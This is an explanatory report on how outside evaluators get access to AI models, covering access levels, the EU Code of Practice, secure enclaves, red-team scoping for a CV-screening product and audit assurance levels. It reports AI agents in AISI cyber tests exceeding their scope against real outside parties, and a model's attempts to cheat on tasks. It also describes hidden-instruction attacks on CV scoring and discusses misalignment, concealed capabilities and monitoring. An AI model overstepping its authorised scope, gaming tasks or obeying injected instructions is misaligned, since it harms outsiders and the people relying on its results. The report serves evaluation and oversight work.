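Charnock and colleagues combine these parts into three levels. Each level includes everything in the one above it in the table.

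| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with checkpoints, a helpful-only version, raw chain of thought and filters that can be switched off | Topics in the training data, system prompt and tools, statements about internal tests, design and performance of safety filters | At least 20 business days | A minor update, or a new model with low risk |
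| AL2 | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks words, the filters' responses | Detailed test methods, settings of the product in use | At least 20 business days | A significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards any goal, direct access to the filters | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | A decision to release that depends on the results |

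The access levels describe only what an evaluator receives, whereas the AI Assurance Levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues grade how much confidence an audit supports.

The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access, which can mean accepted best practice, the state of the art beyond that, or still more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3, respectively. They think developers could clearly provide AL2 now, because existing contracts and technical safeguards can handle most of its risks.

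Calling AL1 the minimum may understate what the Code expects. Under one recital in the European Commission's text, appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a developer can conclusively rule out the risk by simpler means. On that reading, AL2 would be the normal requirement for a risky model. Charnock and colleagues themselves accept that following best practice may not be enough to comply.

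AL1, the lowest access level, gives evaluators 20 business days, which is more than some had in practice. Outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a quarter of that time. Few evaluators seem to have had the full 20 days, so "best practice" here partly means what the Code asks for. The paper relied on public reports, so it may have missed deeper access that companies gave in private.

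### What the Code requires

Appendix 3.4 of the Code lists what developers must provide to the teams that evaluate their most capable models, and Appendix 3.5 extends the list to independent outside evaluators. Developers must give both groups adequate access to the model, which "as appropriate" can include activations, gradients and the version with the fewest safeguards. They must also provide relevant information, such as the system prompt, training data and past results, and enough time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most risks and methods. Evaluators also need a computing budget that allows for long runs and repeats, and engineering help to find software faults that might make a model look less capable than it is.

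Developers that sign the Code must use outside evaluators when they carry out a full assessment of systemic risk, which they must do at least before releasing a model. One of two exemptions covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one with regard to the same risk. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on light tests of its general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible increases. The developer must also know of no other difference that could materially raise the risk.

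The earlier model must qualify as a "safe reference model". It must have gone through the Code's full assessment or been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, and the developer must understand it well enough and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. A developer could therefore avoid outside testing of a new model by comparing it with an earlier one that no outsider ever tested. The developer makes the comparison itself but must justify the result to the AI Office in its Model Report.

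The second exemption applies when a developer looks for a qualified evaluator but fails to appoint one. The developer must start searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. A think tank called interface had recommended making outside assessment the default, with an exemption only after a failed four-week search. The Code suggests a search of the same length but also exempts similarly safe models.

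How easily a developer's search for outside evaluators can fail depends on who counts as qualified. The Code's criteria are expertise in the particular risk, experience testing models, good information security and a commitment to confidentiality. In June 2026, nearly a year after the Code appeared, the AI Office was still asking experts what qualifications and independence it should expect, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026). Until it decides, developers have considerable freedom to judge applicants unsuitable.

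Under the Code, a developer's Model Report must describe the access and resources that outside evaluators received, unless the evaluators send that information to the AI Office themselves. The Office can then compare the access that developers gave and ask, for example, why one gave evaluators a week and another gave them a month.

None of this helps much with the screening product. The Code's safety chapter requires every developer it covers to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. Unless a developer also identifies discrimination as a systemic risk, the Code gives outsiders no special access to test its model on job applications.

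### Minimum conditions and minimum information

Evaluators and developers have each described what access an assessment needs. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, which announces the forum's launch, describes it as a network of independent organisations that work in the public interest. The forum's standard, AEF-1, sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. As Charnock and colleagues describe AEF-1, evaluators should have enough technical access to assess the characteristics they are testing. Depending on the test, they should also receive system prompts, facts about training, earlier internal results and known weaknesses. The forum recommends fine-tuning access wherever customers can fine-tune the model.

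The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large developers, distinguishes three purposes of outside assessment. Confirmation reviews the developer's work, for example by repeating its tests or checking whether its conclusions follow from them. Robustness means testing the same safety claims by different methods, including attacks on the safeguards. Supplementation adds expertise the developer lacks, for example by having a virologist help design a test.

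An evaluator's needs depend on the purpose of the evaluation. To repeat an earlier test, the evaluator needs a nearly identical model and the exact prompts and scoring rules. A team using its own methods needs less documentation but more time with the model. A red team benefits from a list of known weaknesses.

AEF-1 and the Frontier Model Forum would both fit access to the task, but AEF-1 starts from what the evaluator needs to reach a sound conclusion. The Forum would give assessors only "the minimum information necessary" and protect training data and model parameters especially. This is a normal rule for handling secrets, but it depends on someone knowing in advance what is necessary, and an evaluator looking for unexpected behaviour often doesn't. The Forum also says a version of the model with limited safety training may "potentially be helpful" to a team using its own methods, while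 AL1 includes one as standard.

### What evaluators have received

Some outside evaluators received much more in 2026 than the testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the year before.

| Evaluator and subject | Time | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute and Apollo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A week or less | Access before release |
| METR, AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Four weeks | Each company's most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought; facts about how it used and monitored them |
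| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol | Not stated | The final version and a "railfree" version, with raw chain of thought; a set-up guide; answers to a questionnaire |
| METR, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents | Six days on OpenAI's premises | Records from which it reconstructed the agents' message board, using about 1,300 transcripts |

The second row comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined whole companies instead of single models about to be released. This let METR study what the companies' own agents might do before customers had access to them. The report also describes a closer arrangement at Anthropic, where a METR researcher worked for weeks with access to internal systems to test the software that monitors the company's agents.

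Evaluators reviewing a developer's written argument need documents more than model access. METR (2026) received an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 for its review of that report. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic supplied a draft of its internal review and answered more than two dozen questions.

In these cases, evaluators' information about the companies grew faster than their access to the models. METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol was still black-box, though better than a customer's. Government testers have had deeper access to safeguards. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave British and American institutes several versions of their safety filters, and the filters' scores, design details and known weaknesses.

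The GPT-5.6 Sol test also shows how an evaluator can come to depend on the developer's information. METR tried to estimate how long software tasks can be, measured by the time a skilled person would need, before the model's success rate falls to half. The estimate was about 11 hours if the model's attempts to cheat counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, and METR considered neither figure reliable. It based its conclusion that the model was not far ahead of others partly on the long-term trend and partly on scores shared by OpenAI, the model's developer.

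### Protecting both sides' secrets

Most protection is still contractual. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its published account. METR's informal understanding was that this review would check only for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. In the February pilot, the four companies had no such veto over the final report, but they could remove their own confidential information from it or quietly leave the pilot before approving any of that information for publication.

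For the most sensitive documents, a developer can use a supervised reading room, as companies in other industries do. Evaluators read the material on site, perhaps with an escort, through temporary accounts that record which files they open. The accounts later expire. This arrangement suits a safety report better than a model, because red-teamers need their own tools and may want to run tests overnight. Being on site also does not guarantee wide access. METR spent six days at OpenAI, but the agreed scope of its work excluded how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training.

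Restricted interfaces work better for technical testing. The developer keeps the model on its own servers and lets evaluators request outputs such as log-probabilities or activations. This makes the parameters much harder to steal, but the developer can see every test question. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write that contracts and no-logging promises have long protected test questions at Google. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that such measures may not be enough, because questions can still leak into later training by accident.

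A secure enclave is meant to protect both the developer and the evaluator through hardware. It is a part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the company running the computer cannot read it. The chip holds a secret key, installed at the factory, which it uses to sign a fingerprint of the software running in the enclave. The developer and the evaluator each check that the fingerprint matches the software they agreed on. Then the developer sends the encrypted model, the evaluator sends the encrypted questions, and both approve the code that will use them. The enclave runs the tests and releases the results to whichever side the two chose.

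Each side may also want to hide some of its code. Trask and colleagues propose letting the developer black out the secret parts if a program confirms that they use only operations from an agreed list. This works because a developer's code consists largely of standard operations, such as multiplying tables of numbers, and the secret is how the developer combines them. None of the listed operations can send data out of the enclave, so the evaluator can approve code that it cannot read.

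In summer 2026, Google DeepMind let two organisations test its Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model in an enclave. AVERI, the auditing institute Brundage leads, used unpublished questions from the industry consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about harmful content. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's parameters, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers. OpenMined, which wrote the software, had run a similar trial with Anthropic and the UK institute in 2024, but with an old public model and public questions. MINT Research notes that AVERI graded the answers itself and reported to Google in confidence. The partners published the method but no safety score.

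The pilot fell short of the full design in ways that mattered more to the evaluators than to Google. Rewriting the model's software to use only open components would have taken too much work, so AVERI had to accept some code that nobody could inspect or check against the list. Outsiders could not fully rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its fingerprint, and Google's services signed and verified the report on what was running. Trask and colleagues explain that an enclave is trustworthy as long as the cloud company and the chip maker do not collude. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the model's owner, so AVERI was relying on Google's machines to keep its questions secret from Google.

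Encryption slows computing by less than 5%, according to figures from the chip maker NVIDIA. Legal agreements and code review take far more effort. The pilot used a small model on a single graphics chip, while the largest models would need many encrypted machines working together. Charnock and colleagues hope such tools will eventually make white-box access safe enough to offer, but this pilot tested only the model's answers to questions.

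### Researchers without a contract

Many people test models without any agreement with the developer. At a workshop reported by Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, Rumman Chowdhury of the non-profit Humane Intelligence criticised an arrangement in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". An outsider with an ordinary account can investigate a question that no company would pay to have answered. But red-teaming often looks like misuse, and a developer's terms may forbid it. A researcher who asks a chatbot for bomb-making instructions 500 times, to measure how often it refuses, may lose the account before finishing the test.

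Open models avoid this problem because researchers can run them on their own computers. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 of its model evaluations. Twelve involved a partnership with the developer, and the other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose parameters are public. Researchers without contracts can therefore examine open models more closely than closed ones, which include the most capable models.

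In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour" for research on closed models. Developers would promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts for testing the models in good faith and reporting weaknesses responsibly. But a criminal can claim to be a researcher and send the same prompts. One answer is for an independent body, such as a university, to vet researchers in advance, so that the developer does not choose its own critics. Another is to give suspended researchers a fair appeal.

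The European Commission's Code of Practice requires signatories that have released a model to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe. Signatories must not retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing the model or publishing what they find. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, break EU law on users' confidential data, endanger the public or use their findings as threats. They must also follow the developer's procedure for reporting weaknesses, which can delay publication by up to 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases.

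This protection appears to cover only evaluators the developer has accepted. The developer has to publish its selection criteria, but researchers who are turned down or never apply have to use ordinary accounts under the ordinary terms.

Even a broad promise from the developer would not bind the other firms in the value chain. A researcher testing the screening product might send 1,000 invented CVs through an employer's website. The employer could block them, the system builder could object that the test breaks its terms, and the cloud host could suspend the builder's account if the CVs contained hidden attacks. The researcher would need a similar promise from all three firms to test the whole product safely.

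## Setting the scope of a red-team exercise

An evaluator with good access still has to decide what to attack, because no team can try every input on every part of a product. The scope records what the exercise tests, against which threats, with what access and limits, and for how long. Suppose the builder of the screening product hires a red team that can make 5,000 tries. In each try, the team submits a prepared application and checks whether the product fails. How much the team learns depends largely on what the firms tell it beforehand.

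### Components and threats

The team first lists the product's components. The builder's bill of materials supplies most of the list, and the employer adds its own settings, such as the ten-kilometre rule. If nobody mentions the web search, the team won't design any tests for it.

To choose which threats to test, the team needs to know who uses the product, what has gone wrong before and which weaknesses the builder already knows. The Frontier Model Forum notes that tests of widely available models have to consider what unskilled users could achieve through persistence. This applies to the screening product, since anyone can apply for a job repeatedly. A team that lacks these details about the product may fall back on standard tests, such as asking for bomb-making instructions, which reveal little about a product that scores CVs.

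The team and the builder must also agree on what counts as a failure. They might count it as a failure if a hidden instruction raises an application's score by more than five points out of 100. The builder then has to disclose how much the score varies when someone submits the same application twice. If it already varies by eight points, a rise of six points doesn't show that the instruction had any effect.

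The plan for the screening product could look like this:

| Component | Applicant inflates own score | Someone lowers a rival's score | Equal candidates get unequal scores | Personal data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | Test | Skip: scores each application separately | Test | Test |
| Scoring instructions | Skip: applicants cannot edit them | Skip: rivals cannot edit them | Test | Skip: contain no personal data |
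| CV text extractor | Test | Skip: opens one file at a time | Test | Skip: keeps no files and has no network connection |
| Web search | Test | Test | Test | Skip: searches only for employers' names |
| Employer's settings | Skip: applicants cannot edit them | Skip: rivals cannot edit them | Test | Skip: contain no personal data |

Five components and four threats make 20 pairs to test, but the builder's disclosures let the team rule out ten of them. For example, a rival's CV can't affect another applicant's score through the model, because the model processes only one application at a time. A rival could still publish a false page about the applicant's former employer, so the team has to test that threat against the web search.

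### Version, safeguards and access

The scope then specifies the version of every component and whether the host's filters are on. Readers can't interpret a low failure rate without knowing whether the filters were on.

The host has to disclose any planned updates. If it replaces the screening product's model after 100 of 250 attempts, the team will have 100 attempts on one version and 150 on another, and can't simply combine the results.

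The team's access also affects what it can count as a try. Suppose it hides instructions in white text in 250 CVs and no score changes. The model may have ignored the instructions, or the text extractor may have dropped them before they reached the model. The team needs the host's logs to tell which happened. If the extractor dropped them, all 250 tries tested the product as a whole, but none tested how the model responds to hidden instructions. A later update to the extractor could then expose a weakness in the model that nobody has tested.

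### Limits and stopping rules

Some limits on the scope protect people who never agreed to take part in the exercise. The team should work on a copy of the employer's set-up, because invented CVs in the live queue could push real applicants down the ranking. It should plant misleading pages only on websites it owns. To set these limits, the team needs to know which systems belong to the builder, which belong to other firms, and what those firms permit. Otherwise the cloud host may suspend the builder's account halfway through.

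Cyber tests by OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026 both affected outside parties. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), AI agents exceeded the scope in 10 of its 122 runs and acted against real people and organisations, although AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had not specifically told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible to complete within the scope.

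One of those ten runs used an OpenAI model, and OpenAI explains that AISI considered the model's actions unsanctioned because they involved real outside accounts and services and the task did not require them. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a simpler mistake by an evaluation company. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real internet domain, and in a small fraction of cases the models considered attacking it.

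When an exercise involves AI agents that can act on their own, the evaluator has to set a written boundary, block everything outside it by technical means, open only the connections the task needs, and check that an agent can complete the task without crossing the boundary. AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour of the first alert, but the agents' unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. A stopping rule therefore also needs monitoring that triggers it in time. AISI now requires a reason for granting internet access and is adding monitoring that can block an action during a test.

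For the screening product, the scope could require the team to stop if it reaches a real applicant's data or if the host changes the model. It should also name someone at the builder and someone at the host who can halt the exercise at any hour.

### Dividing 5,000 tries

The team can now divide its budget among the pairs. If the product fails at a rate p and the tries are independent, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a failure rate of 1 in 200, the chance is about 71% with 250 tries and 92% with 500.

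Often the team will see no failures in n trials. This limits how high the failure rate is likely to be, but doesn't prove that it is zero. The usual limit is the 95% upper bound, the failure rate p at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no failures. It solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For large n, p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| How the team divides its tries | Tries per pair | Upper bound if no failures |
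|---|---|---|
| Equally among all 20 pairs | 250 | 1.2% |
| Equally among ten pairs, after disclosure rightly rules out the other ten | 500 | 0.6% |
| As above, but with 20 spot checks on each ruled-out pair | 480, or 20 for a spot check | 0.63%, or about 14% for a spot check |
| Attacks through an undisclosed component | 0 | None |

Accurate disclosure halves the bound without any extra tries. If the disclosure is wrong, the team has no evidence about the pairs it skipped, so the spot checks are worthwhile. They barely weaken the main results and would probably reveal a ruled-out pair that fails often, but would probably miss one that fails rarely.

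The team can divide its tries unevenly among the remaining pairs. If the builder discloses that an earlier version relied on false web pages, the team could give 1,500 tries to each of the two attacks on scores through web search and 250 to each of the other eight pairs. The bounds would then be 0.2% for the two attacks and 1.2% for the other pairs. Results from the builder's own tests can also guide the division, but only if the builder states how many tries it made and what kinds of input they covered.

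Each bound can be wrong up to 5% of the time, so the chance that at least one is wrong grows with the number of pairs. To be 95% confident that all 20 bounds hold, the team would have to raise each one to about 2.4%. With ten pairs and 500 tries each, each bound would be about 1.1%. A report that claims 95% confidence should state whether that applies to each result separately or to all of them together.

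The team also needs to know the host's prices, speed and request limits before it settles on 5,000 tries. If it discovers too late that it can finish only 2,000, each of the 20 pairs gets 100 tries, which gives a bound of 3%. Staff time can be even tighter. A computer might run 5,000 prepared tries overnight, but a tester who writes 40 attacks a day by hand would need 125 days.

### What the bounds assume

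The tries must be independent. If the team submits 250 slight rewordings of one hidden instruction, it learns little more than it would from one. The tries must also resemble the inputs to which the bound applies, so a clean result on English CVs gives no bound for French ones. The product must stay the same throughout, and the team must recognise every failure. If its checks miss one failure in five, a bound of 1.2% becomes 1.5%.

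Adaptive attackers break these assumptions because they use the result of each attempt to choose the next. The team estimates how often a typical attack succeeds, but an attacker needs only one attack that works reliably. Suppose one phrase always earns full marks, but only one in 10,000 of the attacks the team might write contains it. The team has about a 2.5% chance of finding the phrase in 250 tries. An applicant who keeps adjusting their CV after seeing each result might find it within weeks and post it online. Everyone who copies it will then succeed, even though the team's bound was correct for the attacks it sampled.

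Charnock and colleagues write that the results of black-box tests depend on which techniques the evaluator uses. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that even expert teams may miss new methods, and that the most dangerous attacks may emerge only after release, when many different people try to attack the model.

Upper bounds on failure rates are most useful for ordinary failures, such as unequal scores for equally qualified people, because nobody is searching for the worst case. For deliberate attacks, the scope should reserve time for skilled testers who adapt their methods, and the report should describe their effort. An employer can learn more about how hard the product is to cheat from "two experienced testers could not raise a score in 15 days" than from a more precise-looking figure such as "below 1.2%".

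### Agreeing the report in advance

The red team and the developer should agree on what they will report before anyone sees a result. A product that fails 1.2% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 250 tries without a failure. If the developer can order five such batches and publish only a clean one, the chance of having a clean batch to publish rises to about 23%. Charnock and colleagues argue that lasting access to the same version of a model helps stop developers from picking their best runs, because outsiders can repeat the tests.

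The scope can also prevent this by requiring the report to give the number of tries and failures for every pair, including any pair the team planned to test but didn't. If the builder fixes a fault during the exercise, the report should include results from before and after the fix, and the team should restart its count for the new version.

The builder has to state in advance what it will treat as confidential. If it can decide after seeing the results, it may be tempted to call an embarrassing failure rate a trade secret. NTIA warns that non-disclosure agreements can limit what red teams share with the public.

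### Threat-led tests in European finance

EU law sets a procedure for making many of these decisions at large banks and other important financial firms. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires firms chosen by their regulators to undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years. A red team attacks the firm's live systems as a likely attacker would, usually without the defending staff knowing.

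The firm first writes a scope document. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), the firm must list every critical or important function, such as payments between banks, and explain why the test includes or excludes each one. For each included function, it describes the supporting systems, names any outside supplier that runs them, and proposes "flags", the goals that the testers will try to reach. One example flag in the European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Scope Specification Document Guidance* (2025) is to show that an attacker could steal funds by changing the receiving accounts.

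The firm's board and the authority that oversees the test both have to approve the document. An outside threat-intelligence company then typically spends about four weeks studying likely attackers, and proposes scenarios for every function in scope. The firm selects at least three scenarios, with advice from the authority and the testers. The active attack lasts at least 12 weeks.

The testers' plan lists the techniques they may and may not use. It also describes possible "leg-ups", which are help that the firm gives when the testers get stuck. An AI red team's plan could include leg-ups too. For example, if the team can't get past the host's filter within two weeks, the host could switch the filter off so the team can examine the model behind it. The report would then state that the later findings were made with the filter off.

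Under DORA, when a firm buys technology services for a critical function, the contract must also oblige the supplier to take part in these tests and cooperate fully. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) tells banks to consider including a supplier's staff, processes and infrastructure, depending on how much the tested systems rely on them. But the scope document needs to name only the supplier of each system. It may therefore omit that supplier's own suppliers, leaving part of the chain beyond the accountability horizon.

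Testing a shared supplier could harm its other customers or expose their data. DORA therefore allows pooled tests, in which the supplier hires the outside testers directly and several financial firms take part, led by one of those firms. At least one scenario must cover the supplier's underlying systems. For the large banks it supervises, the ECB plans to use pooled tests only in exceptional cases and only if the supplier is willing.

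Pooling could be even more useful for AI, because so many products depend on the same few models. A builder that tests one threat 1,000 times and sees no failures gets a bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. If ten builders each contribute 1,000 tries to a test of the model they share, and there are still no failures, the bound falls to 0.03%. That bound would apply to the shared model but not to each builder's fine-tuned version, so every builder would still need its own tests.

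The authority's attestation, which confirms that the test followed the rules, must also identify any function in scope that the testers did not test. The template in the ECB's *TIBER-EU Attestation Guidance* (2025) also includes the functions that the firm kept out of scope. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Test Summary Report Guidance* (2025) calls for the approved scope and the names of the suppliers it covers. Under DORA, these documents go to the firm and the authorities, but the firm does not have to publish them. DORA would also do little for job applicants if a bank used the screening product, because hiring probably doesn't count as a critical function.

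### Including a supplier or carving it out

Audits of service companies offer a simpler way to handle suppliers. A company that runs payrolls or hosts data for others can hire an auditor to examine its controls and give the auditor's report to its customers. Such reports are called SOC reports in the United States. The IAASB's *International Standard on Assurance Engagements (ISAE) 3402* (2022) sets international rules for similar audits.

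Such a company often relies on suppliers for some of its controls. Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports* gives the examples of hosting, security monitoring and storing backups off site. Under the inclusive method, the auditor tests the supplier's relevant controls and describes both firms in one report. The auditor does not test the supplier's controls under the carve-out method, but AcadiFi's *How do carve-out and inclusive methods handle subservice organizations?*, a guide for accountancy students, explains that the report still describes the supplier's role and lists the controls that the auditor assumes the supplier is operating.

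According to Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports*, carve-outs are the standard approach, and inclusive audits are rare because the supplier has to give another firm's auditor access. The audit firm Schellman says suppliers also dislike the trouble and expense, and many already have reports of their own. Under a carve-out, the audited company must do its own monitoring of the supplier, and its customers have to read both reports.

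A red-team report on the screening product could carve out the developer in the same way. It would state that the team did not examine the developer's training data or its tests of the original model. It would also list assumptions, for example that the host will not change the model without notice. An employer could then ask the host about that assumption before buying, which it might not know to do if the report left out the developer without saying so.

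Carving out a supplier works best when its part behaves the same way for every customer. A locked data centre protects every company with servers in it, so one report on the locks can serve them all. A model's behaviour can change when a builder fine-tunes it or adds instructions, so a good report on the original model doesn't show how the screening product will treat applicants. There may also be no report on the developer that covers hiring. It is safer to include the model as the product uses it and carve out only what the team can't reach, such as the developer's training process.

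The two reports also have to be consistent with each other. If the host assumes in its report that builders filter incoming text, and the builder assumes that the host does, an employer with both reports may believe that the text is filtered twice for hidden instructions when it isn't filtered at all. The employer can find this gap only if both reports list their assumptions.

### How the tested firm can steer the scope

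The tested firm usually has a large say in the scope, for good reasons. It knows the product best, bears the risk of disruption and often pays for the work. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers bring in outside assessors at the times and depths "most likely to produce meaningful test signals", though this lets the developer judge which signals are meaningful.

A firm can set a test's scope in its own favor without lying. The builder of the screening product could exclude the web search because another company runs it, and schedule the test before any employer adds its own settings. If the team then found no failures in 5,000 tries, the builder could truthfully advertise that independent testers had found nothing wrong. NTIA notes a related worry among commenters that firms can "capture" the auditors they pay, even when those auditors meet formal independence rules.

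Some exclusions are reasonable, so the best protection is to disclose them and give someone else a say in them. DORA's scope document requires a reason for every critical function left out. For an AI product, the builder could list every component and threat the team considered, including those it rejected, and publish the reasons for rejecting them with the results. METR disclosed what it excluded from its Hugging Face investigation, so readers know which question the findings don't cover.

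The red team could also keep 1,000 of the 5,000 tries to use as it wished. The ten planned pairs would then get 400 each, and their bound would rise from 0.6% to 0.75%. That small increase is worth accepting because it lets the team look where the builder didn't want it to look. For example, the team could invent a former employer, put the employer's only web page on a server the team owns, and watch whether the product visits it. A visit would reveal a web search that nobody had disclosed.

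DORA's other protection is harder to copy because it depends on a financial authority, which can refuse to approve a scope document that is incomplete or would not lead to an effective test. No authority approves the scope when a builder hires a red team for a hiring product. A large employer could partly fill this role by refusing to buy the product unless it had approved the exclusions. It would probably insist on tests for cheating, because cheating wastes its recruiters' time. It might care less about whether the product confuses applicants' former employers with other companies, because that mistake mostly harms the rejected applicants, who have no say in the scope.

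## Checking that disclosures are true and that the tested model is the one in use

A careful, honest report on the red team's 5,000 tries on the screening product could still mislead an employer. The builder may have told the team something false, for example that the text extractor has no network connection. Or the employer may be using a different version in October from the one the team tested in May. Someone has to look at a firm's records and talk to its staff to catch a false statement, and compare the tested version with the one in use to catch a change. One of those versions usually runs on another company's computers.

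False statements are often honest mistakes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the document of that name, reports that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier (a filter program) that protected against chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic had not noticed the gap at the time, so anyone who asked about that safeguard during those months would probably have received a sincere but wrong answer.

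### What auditors take on trust

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, and at each higher level the auditor relies less on the company's word. A high level means high confidence in the audit's conclusions, which could still be that the company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor still takes on trust | Feasible when, as judged in January 2026 |
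|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Most of what the company states about itself | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | That the sampled records and systems are typical, and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Perhaps early 2027 |
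| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat or a flaw in well-studied cryptography | Perhaps late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor tests one system through an interface, reads the documents the company provides and interviews a few key people. This can reveal a dangerous capability that shows up in standard tests, or a glaring mismatch between a policy and the paperwork, but not that staff ignore the policy. If Anthropic's auditors had worked at this level during the eleven months, they might well have repeated the company's mistake.

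An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. The auditor repeats some of the company's own tests, reads records of its decisions and asks staff in several departments what they actually do. Brundage and colleagues wrote the levels for frontier developers, but the method would also suit the builder of the screening product, which claims to check every update for bias. Suppose the builder has made 40 updates and skipped the check on four. An auditor who picks ten updates at random and asks for the records has about a 70% chance of finding at least one skipped check, but a builder allowed to choose the ten could leave out all four.

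AAL-3 auditors can examine anything in the company for years at a time. They also account for how it used its computing power. If its chips could have done 100 units of work and its declared projects used 70, the auditors ask about the other 30, which might have gone into a model nobody has told them about. At AAL-4, auditors assume that the company is determined to cheat. Several independent teams arrive at short notice, take sample chips apart to look for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues envision using this level for purposes such as checking compliance with an AI agreement between the United States and China.

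None of the assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues considered feasible by mid-2026 can rule out skilled deception by a company. An AAL-2 audit can detect carelessness and cherry-picked results in the areas it samples, but it would probably miss a hidden training run. If a company withholds access, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw the unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors may when a client refuses to produce its records.

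### When a conclusion should expire

Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit certificate list the conditions under which the audit remains valid. If one of them changes materially, the certificate would automatically drop to a lower level or carry a warning until someone reviews the change. Auditors would review things that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions, once or twice a year. A release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review, and software would monitor settings that can change quickly.

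It is hard to decide which changes are material. Accountants have conventions for how large an error in a company's accounts must be before it matters, but nobody has agreed on an equivalent for a model's behaviour. If every corrected typo in the scoring instructions cancelled the certificate, employers would soon ignore the warnings. But if only a new model cancelled it, the certificate would stay valid even after someone added an instruction to penalise career breaks. To settle this, the builder and auditor could score the same 200 applications after each change and treat the old conclusion as expired if more than five of them moved between "interview" and "reject". The threshold of five would be arbitrary, but setting it in advance would prevent the builder from choosing one after seeing the results.

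### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's October 2026 review shows how much an outsider can assess from documents alone. It concerned misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) based its case on eight claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal, and that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. It also claimed that safeguards, including monitoring of models used inside the company, would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. Anthropic rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

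Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, checked this case for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any passage, but it removed nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic commented and kept all their conclusions.

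Their best guess was that Anthropic had the level of risk right as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The reason the risk is low matters as much as the rating itself. If Anthropic's training and monitoring kept the risk low, the conclusion might also apply to the next model it trains and monitors in the same way. But if the model's limited capabilities kept the risk low, the conclusion can't be relied on once Anthropic builds a much more capable model. The headline "Outside reviewers agree that the risk is low" would be accurate but would omit the reason.

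The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public report could therefore have overestimated the monitoring, even if every sentence in the report was true. The reviewers could tell the public that the missing examples reflected poorly on the monitoring, but the public still can't judge how bad they were.

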